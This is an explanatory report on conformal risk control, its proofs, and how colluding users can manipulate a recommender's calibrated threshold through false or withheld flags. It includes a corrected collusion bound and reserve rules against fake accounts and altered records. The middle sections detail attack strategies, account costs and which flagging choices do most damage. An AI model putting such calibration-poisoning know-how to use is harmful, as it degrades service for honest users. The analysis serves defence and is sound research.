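# Conformal risk control with strategic or adversarial users

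## What does conformal risk control guarantee?

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for keeping the average error of an automated system below a level that its operator chooses. The operator takes a finished model, such as an image classifier, a recommender or a language model, and adds an adjustable threshold that makes its outputs more or less cautious. The operator then uses past cases with known outcomes to set the threshold. The method requires no access to the model's internals and no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution, so operators can use it on models they cannot analyse. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a generalisation of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s.

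The guarantee's only assumption about where the cases come from is that the next case resembles the past ones in a precise sense. Medical images do not change because a hospital has picked a threshold, but people sometimes change their behaviour in response to one. A strategic user changes behaviour to get a better outcome from the system, and an adversarial user tries to cause loss or to make the system worse for others. How much of the guarantee still holds with such users depends on which parts of the mathematics they can affect, so the mathematics comes first.

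### Two systems with a threshold

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to video recommendation, using data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform where viewers can flag videos they do not want. A model scores every candidate video for a user. The system drops the videos that score below a threshold λ and shows the best of the rest. A user's loss is the share of the shown videos that the user flags, and the user's loss curve is this loss as a function of λ. To choose λ, the operator needs a calibration set of held-out cases whose losses it can compute at every threshold. Here, the cases are past users with their recorded flags.

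The loss curve must not rise as λ grows, but filtering alone can break this requirement. If a list holds four videos and the user would flag one of them, removing a harmless video raises the flagged share from a quarter to a third. De Toni and colleagues replace filtered videos with ones the user has already watched and not flagged. They did this mainly to keep the lists at full length, but it also helps with the loss curve, since swapping a filtered video for a safe one cannot raise the flagged share. This works only if the repeated videos are safe. When the researchers reused videos without checking how long the user had watched them the first time, some users flagged the repeats and the risk exceeded its target. Restricting the pool to videos with some recorded watch time brought the risk back below the target.

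The other example is a router between two language models. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) pairs a Primary model, which is cheaper or more helpful, with a Guardian, which is more accurate or more careful and may be a human expert. The Primary scores every possible answer, and all answers within λ of its top score become candidates. If there is only one candidate, the system returns it; otherwise the Guardian picks among the candidates. The loss is the gap between the Guardian's highest score for any answer and its highest score for any candidate. Raising λ can only add candidates, so it never increases the loss, which is zero once every answer is a candidate.

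In one experiment, the Primary was GPT-4.1 nano, the Guardian was the full GPT-4.1, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. The loss was 1 when the Guardian would have answered correctly but the candidates didn't include the right answer, and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10, the combined system averaged 76.6% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for the Guardian alone and 55.9% for the Primary alone. It called the Guardian on 62% of the questions and cost about a third less than using the Guardian throughout.

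### The rule and the risk budget

Let n be the number of calibration cases, Lᵢ(λ) the loss curve of case i, B the largest possible loss and α the target level. The next case, whose loss nobody knows yet, has the curve Lₙ₊₁(λ). Conformal risk control deploys the threshold

λ̂ = inf{ λ : (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α },

which is the least conservative threshold that passes the test inside the braces. If none passes, the system uses the most conservative threshold available, λmax. The term B stands in for the unknown loss of the next case: the rule charges for it in advance, at the highest possible price.

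The theorem of Angelopoulos and colleagues is that E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α, under these conditions:

- No loss curve rises as λ grows, and each is right-continuous (where it jumps, its value at the jump is the lower one).
- No loss exceeds B.
- At λmax every loss is at most α, so that a safe setting exists.
- The n + 1 loss curves are exchangeable.

Exchangeability means that the calibration and test cases have the same joint distribution in any order (*NL2RCtrl*, 2026). Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, though they are not independent, so *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) treats exchangeability as a weaker and more fundamental requirement than independent sampling from one population. For the recommender, exchangeability holds if the operator calibrates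 on a random sample of users and the next user is another random draw from the same population, but it fails if the calibration users are volunteers and the system then serves everybody.

Multiplying out the test gives a form that is easier to work with:

L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) ≤ (n + 1)α − B.

The right-hand side is the risk budget, the total loss that the rule allows across the calibration cases. With n = 999, α = 0.10 and B = 1, the budget is 1,000 × 0.10 − 1 = 99. If each loss is either 0 or 1, the operator can lower the threshold as long as no more than 99 of the 999 calibration cases fail. If losses can be fractional, a user who flags half of the videos shown uses half a unit of the budget.

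All cases share the same loss budget. The rule depends only on the total loss, regardless of which users caused it or why, so any loss from one case leaves less of the budget for the others. Once the total passes 99, λ has to rise for everybody. The budget also shows how much data the method needs. With α = 0.10 and B = 1, nine calibration cases give a budget of zero. With fewer than nine, the budget is negative, so the system stays at λmax regardless of the data.

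This accounting applies to every rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases. Given any n + 1 cases, each can serve in turn as the test case while the other n are used for calibration, which gives n + 1 held-out losses. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) shows that such a rule controls the expected loss under all exchangeable distributions exactly when these losses never add up to more than (n + 1)α. (Bai and Ramdas call the full (n + 1)α the budget, without first subtracting B for the unseen case.) A better rule can use more of this budget, but it cannot exceed it and keep the same guarantee.

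### The proof

The argument compares λ̂ with a threshold that nobody can compute in practice. Suppose an analyst could see the loss curve of the test case as well as the n calibration curves. The analyst could then choose

λ* = inf{ λ : (L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ₊₁(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α }.

The safe setting at λmax ensures that some threshold qualifies, and right-continuity ensures that the inequality holds at λ* itself.

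1. *λ̂ is at least as large as λ\*.* Take any λ that passes the practical rule. There, the calibration losses plus B come to at most (n + 1)α. The test loss is no larger than B, so the n + 1 actual losses also come to at most (n + 1)α, and λ passes the analyst's test too. If no λ passes the practical rule, then λ̂ = λmax, which is at least λ* in any case.

2. *This step uses monotonicity.* Since λ̂ ≥ λ* and no loss curve rises, Lₙ₊₁(λ̂) ≤ Lₙ₊₁(λ*). The inequality holds for every single data set, without any averaging.

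3. *This step uses exchangeability.* Shuffling the n + 1 curves would not change λ*, which depends only on the unordered collection. Hold that collection fixed. Under exchangeability each of its members is equally likely to be the test case, so the expected test loss at λ* is the plain average of the n + 1 losses at λ*. By the definition of λ* that average is at most α.

4. Averaging over all possible collections gives E[Lₙ₊₁(λ*)] ≤ α, and step 2 carries the bound over to λ̂.

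The running example has a thousand curves, and their losses at λ* add up to at most 100. A curve picked at random from the thousand therefore has an expected loss of at most 0.10. The proof uses probability only in this random pick. If somebody instead selects the test case based on its loss, that loss can be 1 even though the total is still at most 100.

### How close the expected loss comes to the target

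A system that always ran at λmax would satisfy the theorem too, so it matters that the rule does not overshoot by much. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≥ α − 2B/(n + 1),

provided that the cases are independent and identically distributed, the losses are non-negative, and the probability that a loss curve jumps at any threshold named in advance is zero. In the running example the expected loss then lies between 0.098 and 0.100. One of the two B's comes from the charge for the unseen case, whose real loss may be zero. The other arises because the total loss can fall in steps. Under the no-jump condition two curves almost never jump at the same place, so a single step is at most B, and the rule may have to stop up to one step short of its budget. The authors also construct losses for which the gap comes arbitrarily close to 2B/(n + 1), so the constant cannot be improved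 in general.

The extra conditions matter somewhat in practice. If many scores bunch at round values, a small change in λ can move dozens of cases at once. The expected loss can then be well below α, though the upper bound still holds.

Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 0 or 1. The system returns a set of possible answers and aims to include the true one with probability at least 1 − α. A score s(x, y) measures how badly answer y fits input x, the set contains all answers with a score of at most λ, and the loss is 1 when the true answer's score exceeds λ. With n = 999 and α = 0.10, at most 99 of the true answers in the calibration data may fall outside their sets. So λ̂ is the 900th smallest calibration score, the same quantile that conformal prediction uses. For this loss the lower bound is slightly tighter, at α − 1/(n + 1), or 0.099.

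### An average over calibration draws

The expectation in the theorem averages over both the random calibration set and the next case, so the bound is marginal. An operator usually calibrates once and then serves thousands of people with the same λ̂. The risk of that λ̂ can exceed α, because the theorem only bounds the average risk over possible calibration sets.

For the 0/1 loss, one can calculate how often this happens. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, using the 900th smallest of 999 scores as the threshold gives a true miss rate that follows a Beta(100, 900) distribution, with mean 0.10 and standard deviation of about 0.0095. Nearly half of all calibration draws therefore yield a threshold whose true miss rate is above 0.10, though usually only slightly.

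Angelopoulos and colleagues found much the same in a medical test. Their model marked polyps in images of the gut, and the loss was the fraction of polyp pixels it missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with α = 0.10, measured the risk on the remaining 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The mean risk was 0.0987, just under the target, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. Part of that spread is noise from testing on only 781 images. By a rough calculation, the calibration draw alone accounts for a standard deviation of about 0.0075. If the risks were normally distributed, somewhat more than 40% of the calibrated thresholds would have a risk above 0.10.

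Given these numbers, Conformal Arbitrage states its guarantee too strongly. Overman and Bayati write that calibration ensures that "the long-run frequency (or magnitude) of undesirable events never exceeds" the chosen budget, but their theorem gives only E[L] ≤ α. If an operator deploys one threshold and keeps it, the long-run frequency of bad events settles at the risk of that threshold, which varies from one calibration draw to the next. The claim would be right for an operator who drew a fresh calibration set for every case, which nobody does. The experiments support the weaker statement about expected loss. On TruthfulQA with α = 0.10, the threshold λ̂ had a mean of 0.706 and a standard deviation of 0.031 across 30 random splits. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts with paired answers rated for helpfulness and safety, they check that the mean loss over the 30 splits stays below each target.

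This problem is modest when users are honest, meaning that their inputs and reports do not depend on how the threshold is set, and it shrinks with more data. In an image-classification test with 30,000 calibration cases and a target of 0.05, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured a standard deviation of only 0.0011. An operator who wants assurance about the specific threshold in use can turn to two related methods, risk-controlling prediction sets and Learn then Test. These bound that threshold's risk with high probability over the calibration draw, but they usually choose a more cautious threshold.

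The guarantee is also an average over test cases. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues (*ReCIRC*, 2026) repeated the polyp task and found that the share of missed pixels rose sharply on the hardest images while the overall average stayed near 0.10. A larger calibration set does not fix this problem, which matters once someone can choose to send hard cases.

### What work in 2026 adds

Many useful losses are not monotone. If a classifier may decline to answer, its error rate on the questions it does answer can rise or fall as it declines more often. Without monotonicity, the original rule can fail completely. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the loss at every threshold except the last is an independent coin flip that usually comes up 1. With enough thresholds, one of them will have a low average loss on the calibration set by luck. The rule selects that threshold, and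 the expected loss on the next case can be almost as large as B. The original repair replaces each loss at λ with the worst loss at λ or any more conservative threshold. This restores the guarantee but makes the system very cautious when the loss curves are far from monotone.

In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) study an operator who chooses among m candidate thresholds using n calibration cases. If the cases are independent, the expected loss exceeds the target α by at most an amount of order √(log m / n), and they show that this rate cannot be improved in general for this selection rule. With 1,000 calibration cases and 100 thresholds, their bound on the excess is 0.0563, more than half of a 0.10 target. To guarantee an expected loss of at most 0.10, the operator therefore has to calibrate to a target of about 0.044.

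*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) splits the proof into two parts. First, monotonicity makes the rule stable, meaning that adding or removing one case does not raise the average risk. Second, stability and exchangeability together give the bound. Other stable procedures can replace the monotone one, but the bound then includes an excess that depends on how stable they are. This relaxes step 2 of the proof but leaves step 3 unchanged, so it does not help an operator who fears manipulation.

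Bai and Ramdas address the opposite problem, that the original rule can keep the risk further below the target than the guarantee requires. For each possible next case, their procedure, recertification, computes how much of (n + 1)α the held-out losses would leave over and divides the remainder equally among the n + 1 positions. It then lowers the threshold as far as these shares allow for every possible next case. The result is never more conservative than the original rule on any calibration set, and it keeps the guarantee. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, with 50 calibration images and a target of 15%, repeated recertification raised the average risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and cut the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92. With 999 cases there is less to gain, because the original rule already comes within 0.002 of the target under the conditions of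 the lower bound. The gap between the risk and the target is also a small safety margin when the assumptions fail, and recertification removes most of it.

### Where users can interfere

All of these results assume exchangeability, which users can break in three ways. First, they can falsify the reports that go into the calibration set, which changes the sum that the rule compares with its budget. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni et al., 2026) shows that coordinated "Not Interested" clicks push a recommender towards stricter filtering for everyone. Second, users can choose their test inputs after the threshold is set, so the next case is no longer a random pick from the collection. Third, if the operator keeps updating the threshold from live feedback, users can change that feedback in response to each new setting, so each threshold affects the data used to set the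 next one.

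## How do false reports use up the risk budget?

"Not Interested" buttons often do less than users expect. Kuaishou kept showing some users videos they had already flagged, and Northeastern University (2026) reported research showing that TikTok's button does not always work as advertised. De Toni and colleagues designed their 2025 recommender so that these clicks would affect what users see. But because its rule depends only on the total loss, a false click uses up as much of the risk budget as a sincere one.

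### A recommender that counts clicks

After the filter drops the videos that score below λ, a second model ranks the rest by predicted watch time, and the system shows the top 20. A user who would flag one of those 20 has a loss of 0.05 at that threshold.

Filtering alone can leave nothing to show. If the scoring model gives its highest score to the one video the user dislikes, any threshold strict enough to remove that video also removes all the others, so the system fills the gaps with repeats of safe videos. In tests with four scoring models, the share of flagged videos fell by at least as much as the target required, and filling the gaps hurt ranking quality less than plain removal did. But to eliminate flagged videos altogether, the system had to replace or remove every video on the list, which leaves people with only repeats, or nothing if the repeats run out. On Kuaishou, repeats were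 only 2.6% of the videos people watched.

The test data come from KuaiRand, a public dataset of one month of Kuaishou viewing in 2022. De Toni and colleagues kept only the users who gave any negative feedback that month, about 29% of the total. Even among these users, 60% flagged fewer than one in 1,000 videos they saw, and 96% fewer than one in 100.

### The published bound and its mistake

In *With a Little Help From My Friends*, their 2026 paper, De Toni and colleagues ask what colluding users could do to this recommender through the calibration set. Suppose that K of the n calibration users collude and that their mean loss is r. Theorem 1 of the paper gives this bound for an honest user:

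E[honest loss] ≤ max{0, α − εr}, with ε = K/(n + 1).

K colluders with a loss of r use up Kr units of the risk budget, and the honest users share the rest. With n = 999 and α = 0.10, fifty colluders with a loss of 1 use 50 units, and the bound for honest users falls from 0.10 to 0.05. Since r cannot be negative, the bound never rises above α. The authors conclude that adversarial coordination "can only strengthen the formal risk-control guarantees", and that the harm is worse recommendations.

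The budget argument is sound, but the bound doesn't follow from it. If we move the colluders' losses to the right-hand side of the rule's test, we get

(honest calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α − εr.

The proof applies the ordinary guarantee to this rule, which looks like the ordinary rule with a lower target, but that guarantee requires the sum to include the losses of all n calibration cases. Here the sum has only n − K terms, while the denominator still counts all n users. In effect, the proof counts the K colluders as extra honest users with zero loss, which understates the honest users' average loss.

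Relabelling some honest users as colluders shows that the formula must be wrong. If we call 200 of 999 honest users colluders without changing their behaviour, their mean loss is still about 0.10, like everybody else's, but the formula now gives an upper bound of 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08 on the honest loss. If we call 500 of them colluders, the bound drops to 0.05. Yet the data and the threshold haven't changed, and the lower bound of Angelopoulos and colleagues puts the expected loss at 0.098 or more whenever its conditions hold.

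A Social Science Research Council listing has a reworded abstract by De Toni and colleagues that repeats the paper's main results. No version with a corrected theorem seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### A corrected bound

The proof of the original guarantee extends to colluders with only one change. The result below is this report's own calculation, not a published theorem.

We treat the K colluders' loss curves as fixed and write r(λ) for their mean loss at threshold λ. The other n + 1 − K curves are honest, with n − K from calibration users and one from the test user. Only these need to be exchangeable with one another.

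1. Imagine again an analyst who can see every curve. The analyst picks λ*, the least conservative threshold at which the losses of all the honest users (including the test user) and all the colluders add up to at most (n + 1)α. As in the original proof, λ̂ is at least as large as λ*, so the test user's loss at λ̂ is no larger than at λ*.

2. Shuffling the honest curves does not move λ*. The test user is therefore equally likely to be any of the n + 1 − K honest users, and the expected test loss at λ* is their total loss divided by n + 1 − K. By the choice of λ*, that total is at most (n + 1)α − K·r(λ*).

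3. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by n + 1 gives

E[honest loss] ≤ (α − εr) / (1 − ε),

where r is the colluders' mean loss at λ*, averaged over data sets if it varies.

The published formula lacks the division by 1 − ε, the honest users' share. With that division, the bound equals the target α if the colluders' reported loss r equals α. If r is greater than α, the bound is below α and collusion strengthens the guarantee. If r is less than α, the bound is above α and collusion weakens it.

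If the colluders report the same loss at every threshold, the honest users get ordinary conformal risk control with n − K calibration cases and the corrected bound as its target. The lower bound of Angelopoulos and colleagues then applies, so under its conditions the honest loss is at most 2B/(n + 1 − K) below the corrected bound. The table gives the results for n = 999, α = 0.10 and B = 1.

| Colluders K | Their loss r | Published upper bound | Corrected upper bound | Lower bound on honest loss |
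|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.0900 | 0.0909 | 0.0889 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.0500 | 0.0526 | 0.0505 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1053 | 0.1032 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.0800 | 0.1000 | 0.0975 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.1250 | 0.1225 |

In every row except the first, the honest users' expected loss must be higher than the published upper bound allows. The error is small when there are few colluders. When they make up 1% of the calibration set, the two formulas differ by a factor of only 1/0.99, so the error barely affects the paper's experiments, most of which use collectives of about that size. It does matter for the claim that collusion can only strengthen the guarantee. That claim is false whenever the colluders keep quiet.

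The first of two qualifications is that step 2 assumes the colluders choose their reports without knowing the honest users' loss curves. If they see those curves first and tailor their reports to them, the honest curves may no longer be exchangeable once we hold the colluders' curves fixed. A weaker bound still holds as long as losses cannot be negative. Whatever the colluders report, the threshold is at least as strict as it would be if they all reported zero, so by falsifying their calibration reports, K users can raise the honest users' expected loss to at most α/(1 − ε).

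Second, the colluders may report so much loss that no threshold passes the test. The published formula then gives a bound of zero, but the system runs at λmax, where the honest loss may not be zero. In the recommender, it is zero if the repeated videos are safe, but the general theorem assumes only that it is at most α.

### Over-reporting and under-reporting

Over-reporting makes the filter too strict. In the running example, the budget is 99 units. If a hundred users report a loss of 1 at every threshold, they exceed it, so no threshold passes and everybody gets the most conservative setting, even if the other 899 calibration users have no complaints. When B = 1, this takes just over (n + 1)α − B users, or roughly a share α of the calibration set. Fewer users can therefore force this setting on a more cautious operator, who sets a lower α. With a target of 0.05, the budget is 49 units,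 and fifty users are enough.

Colluders can't easily keep their loss at 1 in the actual recommender, because a stricter filter also removes the videos they flagged. A user who flags everything comes close, because there are no unflagged videos to serve as repeats, and every list the system can offer consists entirely of flagged videos until the filter has removed them all. With a hundred such users, the threshold would have to rise until at least one of them had an empty list, which may happen slightly below λmax. But a platform would probably notice people who flag everything, so a realistic attack has to use fewer flags.

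Under-reporting has the opposite effect. Suppose the owner of a network of spam channels runs 200 accounts that watch videos and never flag one. If all 200 are among the 999 calibration users, they add nothing to the total loss, so the 799 honest users can account for the whole budget of 99. Their expected loss can then reach 0.125, although the operator asked for 0.10. The operator's own check would not reveal the problem, because the recorded average over all calibration users is still below 0.10.

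One over-reporter has a much larger effect than one under-reporter. With α = 0.10, a colluder with a loss of 1 is 0.90 above the target, while a colluder with a loss of 0 is only 0.10 below it, so one over-reporter cancels out nine under-reporters. Fifty silent accounts raise the bound only from 0.100 to 0.105, and silent accounts would have to make up about half of the calibration set to double the honest users' risk. Under-reporting refutes the claim about strengthening, but its effect would hardly be noticeable at the scale of the published experiments.

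Users can affect the average in the same way without lying, by never flagging anything. Of the sampled Kuaishou users, 71% flagged nothing in a month. If a platform calibrated on all users and that 71% never flagged anything, the other 29% could have an expected loss of up to 3.4 times the target while the average still met it. It is also unclear how many of the silent users were content. Flagging on Kuaishou takes several steps, 21% of the recorded views had no watch time, and De Toni and colleagues suggest that many people skip what they dislike. The guarantee bounds the flags that people would record, which may be far fewer than the videos they would rather not see.

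### Who would coordinate, and how many accounts would they need?

Users engage in algorithmic collective action when they coordinate the data they give a learning system in order to change its outputs. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied fans who rearrange their playlists so that a music service recommends a chosen song to other people. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Applications of algorithmic collective action*, groups that controlled less than 0.01% of the training data got their song recommended up to 40 times as often as an average song that appeared equally often in that data. Other songs kept most of their recommendations.

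Such campaigns need not be hostile. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, analyse movements whose members deliberately interact with content they think an algorithm suppresses, so that it reaches more people. Members of a mass-flagging campaign could also mean well, believing that a stricter filter protects everybody, but the budget would shrink by the same amount as if they wanted to ruin the service. The corrected bound therefore depends only on what users report, not on their motives.

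*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) examines two groups that act on the same system with different aims, and warns that they can interact in unexpected ways. In conformal risk control the basic interaction is simple, because the rule only adds up losses. If ten users report a loss of 1 and ninety report 0, their mean loss is 0.10, so with a target of 0.10 the bound for everyone else is unchanged. An operator who looked only at the threshold would not detect either group.

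De Toni and colleagues stress how small the group can be, giving the example of 40 users in a calibration set of about 4,000, or about 1%. But if the platform draws its calibration set at random, colluders will make up about the same share of the sample as they do of all users. Kuaishou has more than 300 million daily users, so a group would need about three million accounts to expect to make up 1% of the sample. If the platform calibrates only on people who have flagged something, as the researchers did, the number falls to somewhat under a million. Forty accounts are enough only on a very small platform, or where colluders can get themselves into the sample, for instance by volunteering when the operator asks for participants.

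Buying the accounts may not be very expensive. De Toni and colleagues cite prices of $0.80 to $3 for hiring 100 real people to interact with a profile. At those rates, three million would cost $24,000 to $90,000, though sellers probably couldn't supply that many. They also note that some platforms let one person open dozens of accounts.

### The KuaiRand experiment

To measure the damage, De Toni and colleagues simulated attacks on the recommender with the KuaiRand data. They reused the best scoring model and the calibration and test data from the 2025 study. They randomly chose between 0.1% and 10% of the calibration users as colluders and replaced those users' real flags with coordinated ones. They then recomputed the threshold, without changing the scoring model, and measured the effect on honest users' recommendations.

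In most of the simulations, each colluder flagged 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they had been shown. The researchers stopped at 10% because a platform would probably detect and remove anyone who flagged more. They compared five ways of choosing what to flag. The most damaging was to flag the videos the system rates as least likely to be unwanted. The filter removes those last, so the colluders' losses stay high as the threshold rises. This strategy requires the platform's internal risk scores, which users cannot normally see, and the researchers treat it as a worst case. Three other strategies relied on information users can see (the number of likes, the position in the feed and the category tag), and the fifth was to flag at random.

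The results use two standard measures. The first, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the most relevant videos are near the top of the list. Recall is the share of the relevant videos that make it into the list at all, which here has 20 places. The authors report the loss in either measure as

Reduction = (score without colluders − score with colluders) / (colluders' share of the calibration set).

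A Reduction of 0 means no effect, and the authors call a Reduction of 1 proportional and anything above 1 disproportionate. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner interpret their own measure the same way, but a value of 1 has a natural meaning there, since the model then recommends the song as often as it appears in the training data. For Reduction, it is less clear why a drop of 0.01 in nDCG is the right baseline for a group of 1% of the users. Reduction also has a ceiling that depends on the size of the group. Because nDCG cannot drop by more than 1, the Reduction for a group of 10% can never exceed 10, while for a group of 0.1% it could in principle reach 1,000. Small groups can thus look more efficient than large ones simply because a large group has already lowered nDCG as far as it can go.

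Multiplying the Reduction by the colluders' share of users gives the absolute drop, which is more informative. The researchers set the target at a 25% cut in unwanted content. With insider knowledge, and with each colluder flagging only 0.1% of videos, a group of about four people produced a Reduction of up to 5 in nDCG and 20 in recall. Those are absolute drops of 0.005 and 0.02, which few viewers would notice. When colluders flagged 10% of videos, the Reduction rose to as much as 40 in nDCG and 300 in recall. At a group size of 0.2%, the researchers report a loss of about 10% of nDCG and 60% of recall. A Reduction of 300 times a share of 0.002 is 0.6, so these percentages appear to be points on the 0-to-1 scale, not fractions of the original score. The headline result, that 1% of users can lower nDCG by up to 20%, also assumes this insider strategy.

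The strategies open to ordinary users had much less effect. When colluders flagged fewer than 1% of videos, none of these strategies appreciably affected quality. When they flagged 10%, every strategy did, reducing nDCG by up to 10 and recall by up to 40. At a group size of 0.2%, flagging popular videos reduced nDCG by about 2% and recall by about 10%. An effective attack therefore needs either access to the platform's scores or a rate of flagging that only a few percent of real users reach. The authors point out that outsiders have reconstructed other recommenders from their outputs, which could supply the scores, but they did not test this.

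Honest users saw fewer unwanted videos than they would have without the attack, as expected from the budget argument, but they also saw more repeats. When 1% of users colluded and flagged 10% of videos, up to 80% of the recommendations under the insider strategy were videos the user had already seen.

Some of the measured loss of quality comes from how the researchers in the 2025 study scored repeats. They removed all test videos from the pool of possible repeats, so a repeat can never count towards recall, even if the viewer would gladly watch it again. The drop in recall is nearly a count of the new videos that the system replaced. For nDCG, they used the watch time from the first viewing as the value of a repeat, which they acknowledge may misjudge how interesting the video is the second time. The rise in repetition is therefore better evidence of harm than the exact size of either drop.

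An offline simulation also leaves out how viewers and the platform would respond. Viewers who got 80% repeats might stop watching, or click "Not Interested" out of boredom, which would tighten the filter further. The platform might notice the campaign and delete the accounts. The researchers also randomly split the viewing records rather than the users, so many test users also supplied calibration data, and the experiment provides little evidence about newcomers. It used only one dataset from one platform. A 2026 notice of accepted journal articles, *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations*, describes tests of the recommender on music-streaming data as well, but those tests concern how well the filter works with ordinary feedback, not what colluders can do to it.

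### Why rare honest feedback makes the attack stronger

If the target were 0.10, colluders who flag a tenth of their videos would change nothing, because their loss would equal the target. They do so much harm on Kuaishou because honest users there flag so few videos, and the target has to be low to match.

Suppose there are 3,999 calibration users and that, without a filter, people flag 0.2% of the videos in their lists, which is about the rate De Toni and colleagues measured for two categories of video. The losses then total about 8 units. The operator wants to cut the rate by a quarter, to 0.15%, which gives a budget of 4,000 × 0.0015 − 1 = 5 units. Without collusion, the filter has to reduce the total from about 8 units to 5.

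If 40 of the users collude and each keeps a loss of 0.10, they use 4 of the 5 units. The remaining 3,959 users have unfiltered losses totaling 7.9, which must now be reduced to 1 unit, so the filter must remove about 87% of their unwanted videos instead of the 25% the operator asked for. Each colluder adds as much loss as 50 honest users do without the filter. The colluders' 4 units disappear only once the filter is strict enough to remove the videos they flagged, so they benefit from flagging the videos that the filter removes last.

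Honest users can have the same effect unintentionally. In the 2025 study, De Toni and colleagues divided users into light flaggers, who flagged fewer than one in 1,000 videos, and heavy flaggers, who flagged more. At strict targets, unwanted content fell more for light flaggers than for heavy flaggers. They infer that heavy flaggers disproportionately influence the shared threshold, and that light flaggers could have had the same level of protection with fewer videos removed. An operator who looked only for unusually active flaggers would have trouble distinguishing a conspiracy from this honest minority. The 2026 paper proposes giving each user a separate threshold, so that nobody's flags affect anybody else's feed.

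### Can colluders suppress a particular kind of content?

A group that dislikes cooking videos, for example, might flag them to drive them off the platform. De Toni and colleagues tested this tactic with one of the most common tags in the data. One set of colluders flagged every video with that tag, while another flagged the same share of videos (about 10%) at random. For groups of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of users, they found no appreciable difference between the two strategies in how often honest users saw videos with the tag.

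This is expected from the rule, because the loss records how many of the shown videos a user flagged, not which ones. The sum of the losses therefore contains no information about the content, and the colluders can change only λ.

Still, a higher λ does not affect all content equally. De Toni and colleagues also looked at two categories that honest users flag equally often, about twice in every 1,000 videos. With no colluders, a target of halving the unwanted content cut the exposure of one category by nearly 30% and left the other almost unchanged, because the scoring model rated the two differently. A campaign against the first category could exploit this without flagging that category, since anything that raises the threshold would push it down. Its members would have to choose their target by luck or know which content the model already rates as likely to be unwanted, and they would make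 everybody's feed more repetitive. De Toni and colleagues did not test such a campaign, so their finding that reporting cannot suppress chosen groups applies only to flagging a group directly, and only to the one tag they tried.

The result also depends on their keeping the scoring model fixed. Real platforms retrain their models on user feedback. Once "Not Interested" clicks enter the training data, it matters which video each click was about, and a group that flags one category could teach the model to score that category as risky. The playlist campaign that Baumann and Mendler-Dünner studied also worked through training data, using less than 0.01% of it.

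## How can the calibration data be protected?

An operator usually cannot tell which reports are false, but it may know roughly how many there could be. That estimate is enough to protect honest users against under-reporting, because losses cannot be negative and each false report can therefore hide only a limited amount of loss.

The amount depends on how the attacker gets into the data. Someone who opens false accounts adds cases to the calibration set but doesn't change the genuine ones. Someone who bribes a labeller or breaks into the database can choose which genuine cases to alter. These two threats need different rules. Both rules, and the calculations below that build on them, are this report's own and not published theorems.

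### Reserves for added accounts and altered records

Suppose that at most K of the n calibration cases come from false accounts. The other n − K are honest, and the next honest user is exchangeable with them. If the operator knew which cases were honest, it could run the ordinary rule on those alone and require

honest losses + B ≤ (n + 1 − K)α.

The operator cannot compute the left-hand side, but it can compute the total over all n cases. This is at least as large, because a false account cannot report less than zero. A safe rule for added accounts is therefore

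L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ≤ (n + 1 − K)α.

Any threshold that passes this test would also pass the honest-only test. The deployed threshold is therefore at least as strict as the one the honest data alone would give, and since a stricter threshold never increases the loss, the expected honest loss stays at or below α. The comparison holds for every data set, so the bound holds even if the colluders see the honest reports before choosing their own.

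For altered records, suppose that all n cases were genuine and an attacker then changed at most K of them. Each changed record had a true loss of at most B and now shows a loss of at least zero. The true total can exceed the recorded total by at most KB, so the operator should require

L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + (K + 1)B ≤ (n + 1)α.

The table shows the total loss that each rule permits when n = 999, α = 0.10 and B = 1.

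| K | Permitted total, added accounts | Permitted total, altered records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 98 | 89 |
| 50 | 94 | 49 |
| 99 | 89.1 | 0 |
| 200 | 79 | none (the system stays at λmax) |

Each false account lowers the total loss the operator can allow by α, or 0.10 units, while each altered record lowers it by B, or a full unit. A false account takes a place that the ordinary rule had counted as an honest user's, with an allowance of α, but it doesn't affect which honest users are in the sample. An attacker who can alter records can search the data for fifty users with a loss of 1 and set their losses to zero. The 949 untouched users are then unusually satisfied and no longer resemble the next user. If the attacker had to pick records without regard to their losses, such as by hijacking accounts at random, the untouched records would still be a fair sample, and lowering the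 total by α per altered record would be enough.

Without any reserve, fifty altered records can raise the honest users' expected loss to 0.150, compared with 0.105 for fifty silent accounts.

The gap is even wider when honest feedback is rare. In the earlier example with 3,999 calibration users and a target of 0.15%, the budget was 5 units. Reserving for 40 added accounts lowers it to 4.94, but reserving for five altered records lowers it to zero. When flags are this sparse, a recommender's operator can't realistically adjust the threshold to allow for database tampering, and has to prevent it with access controls and logs.

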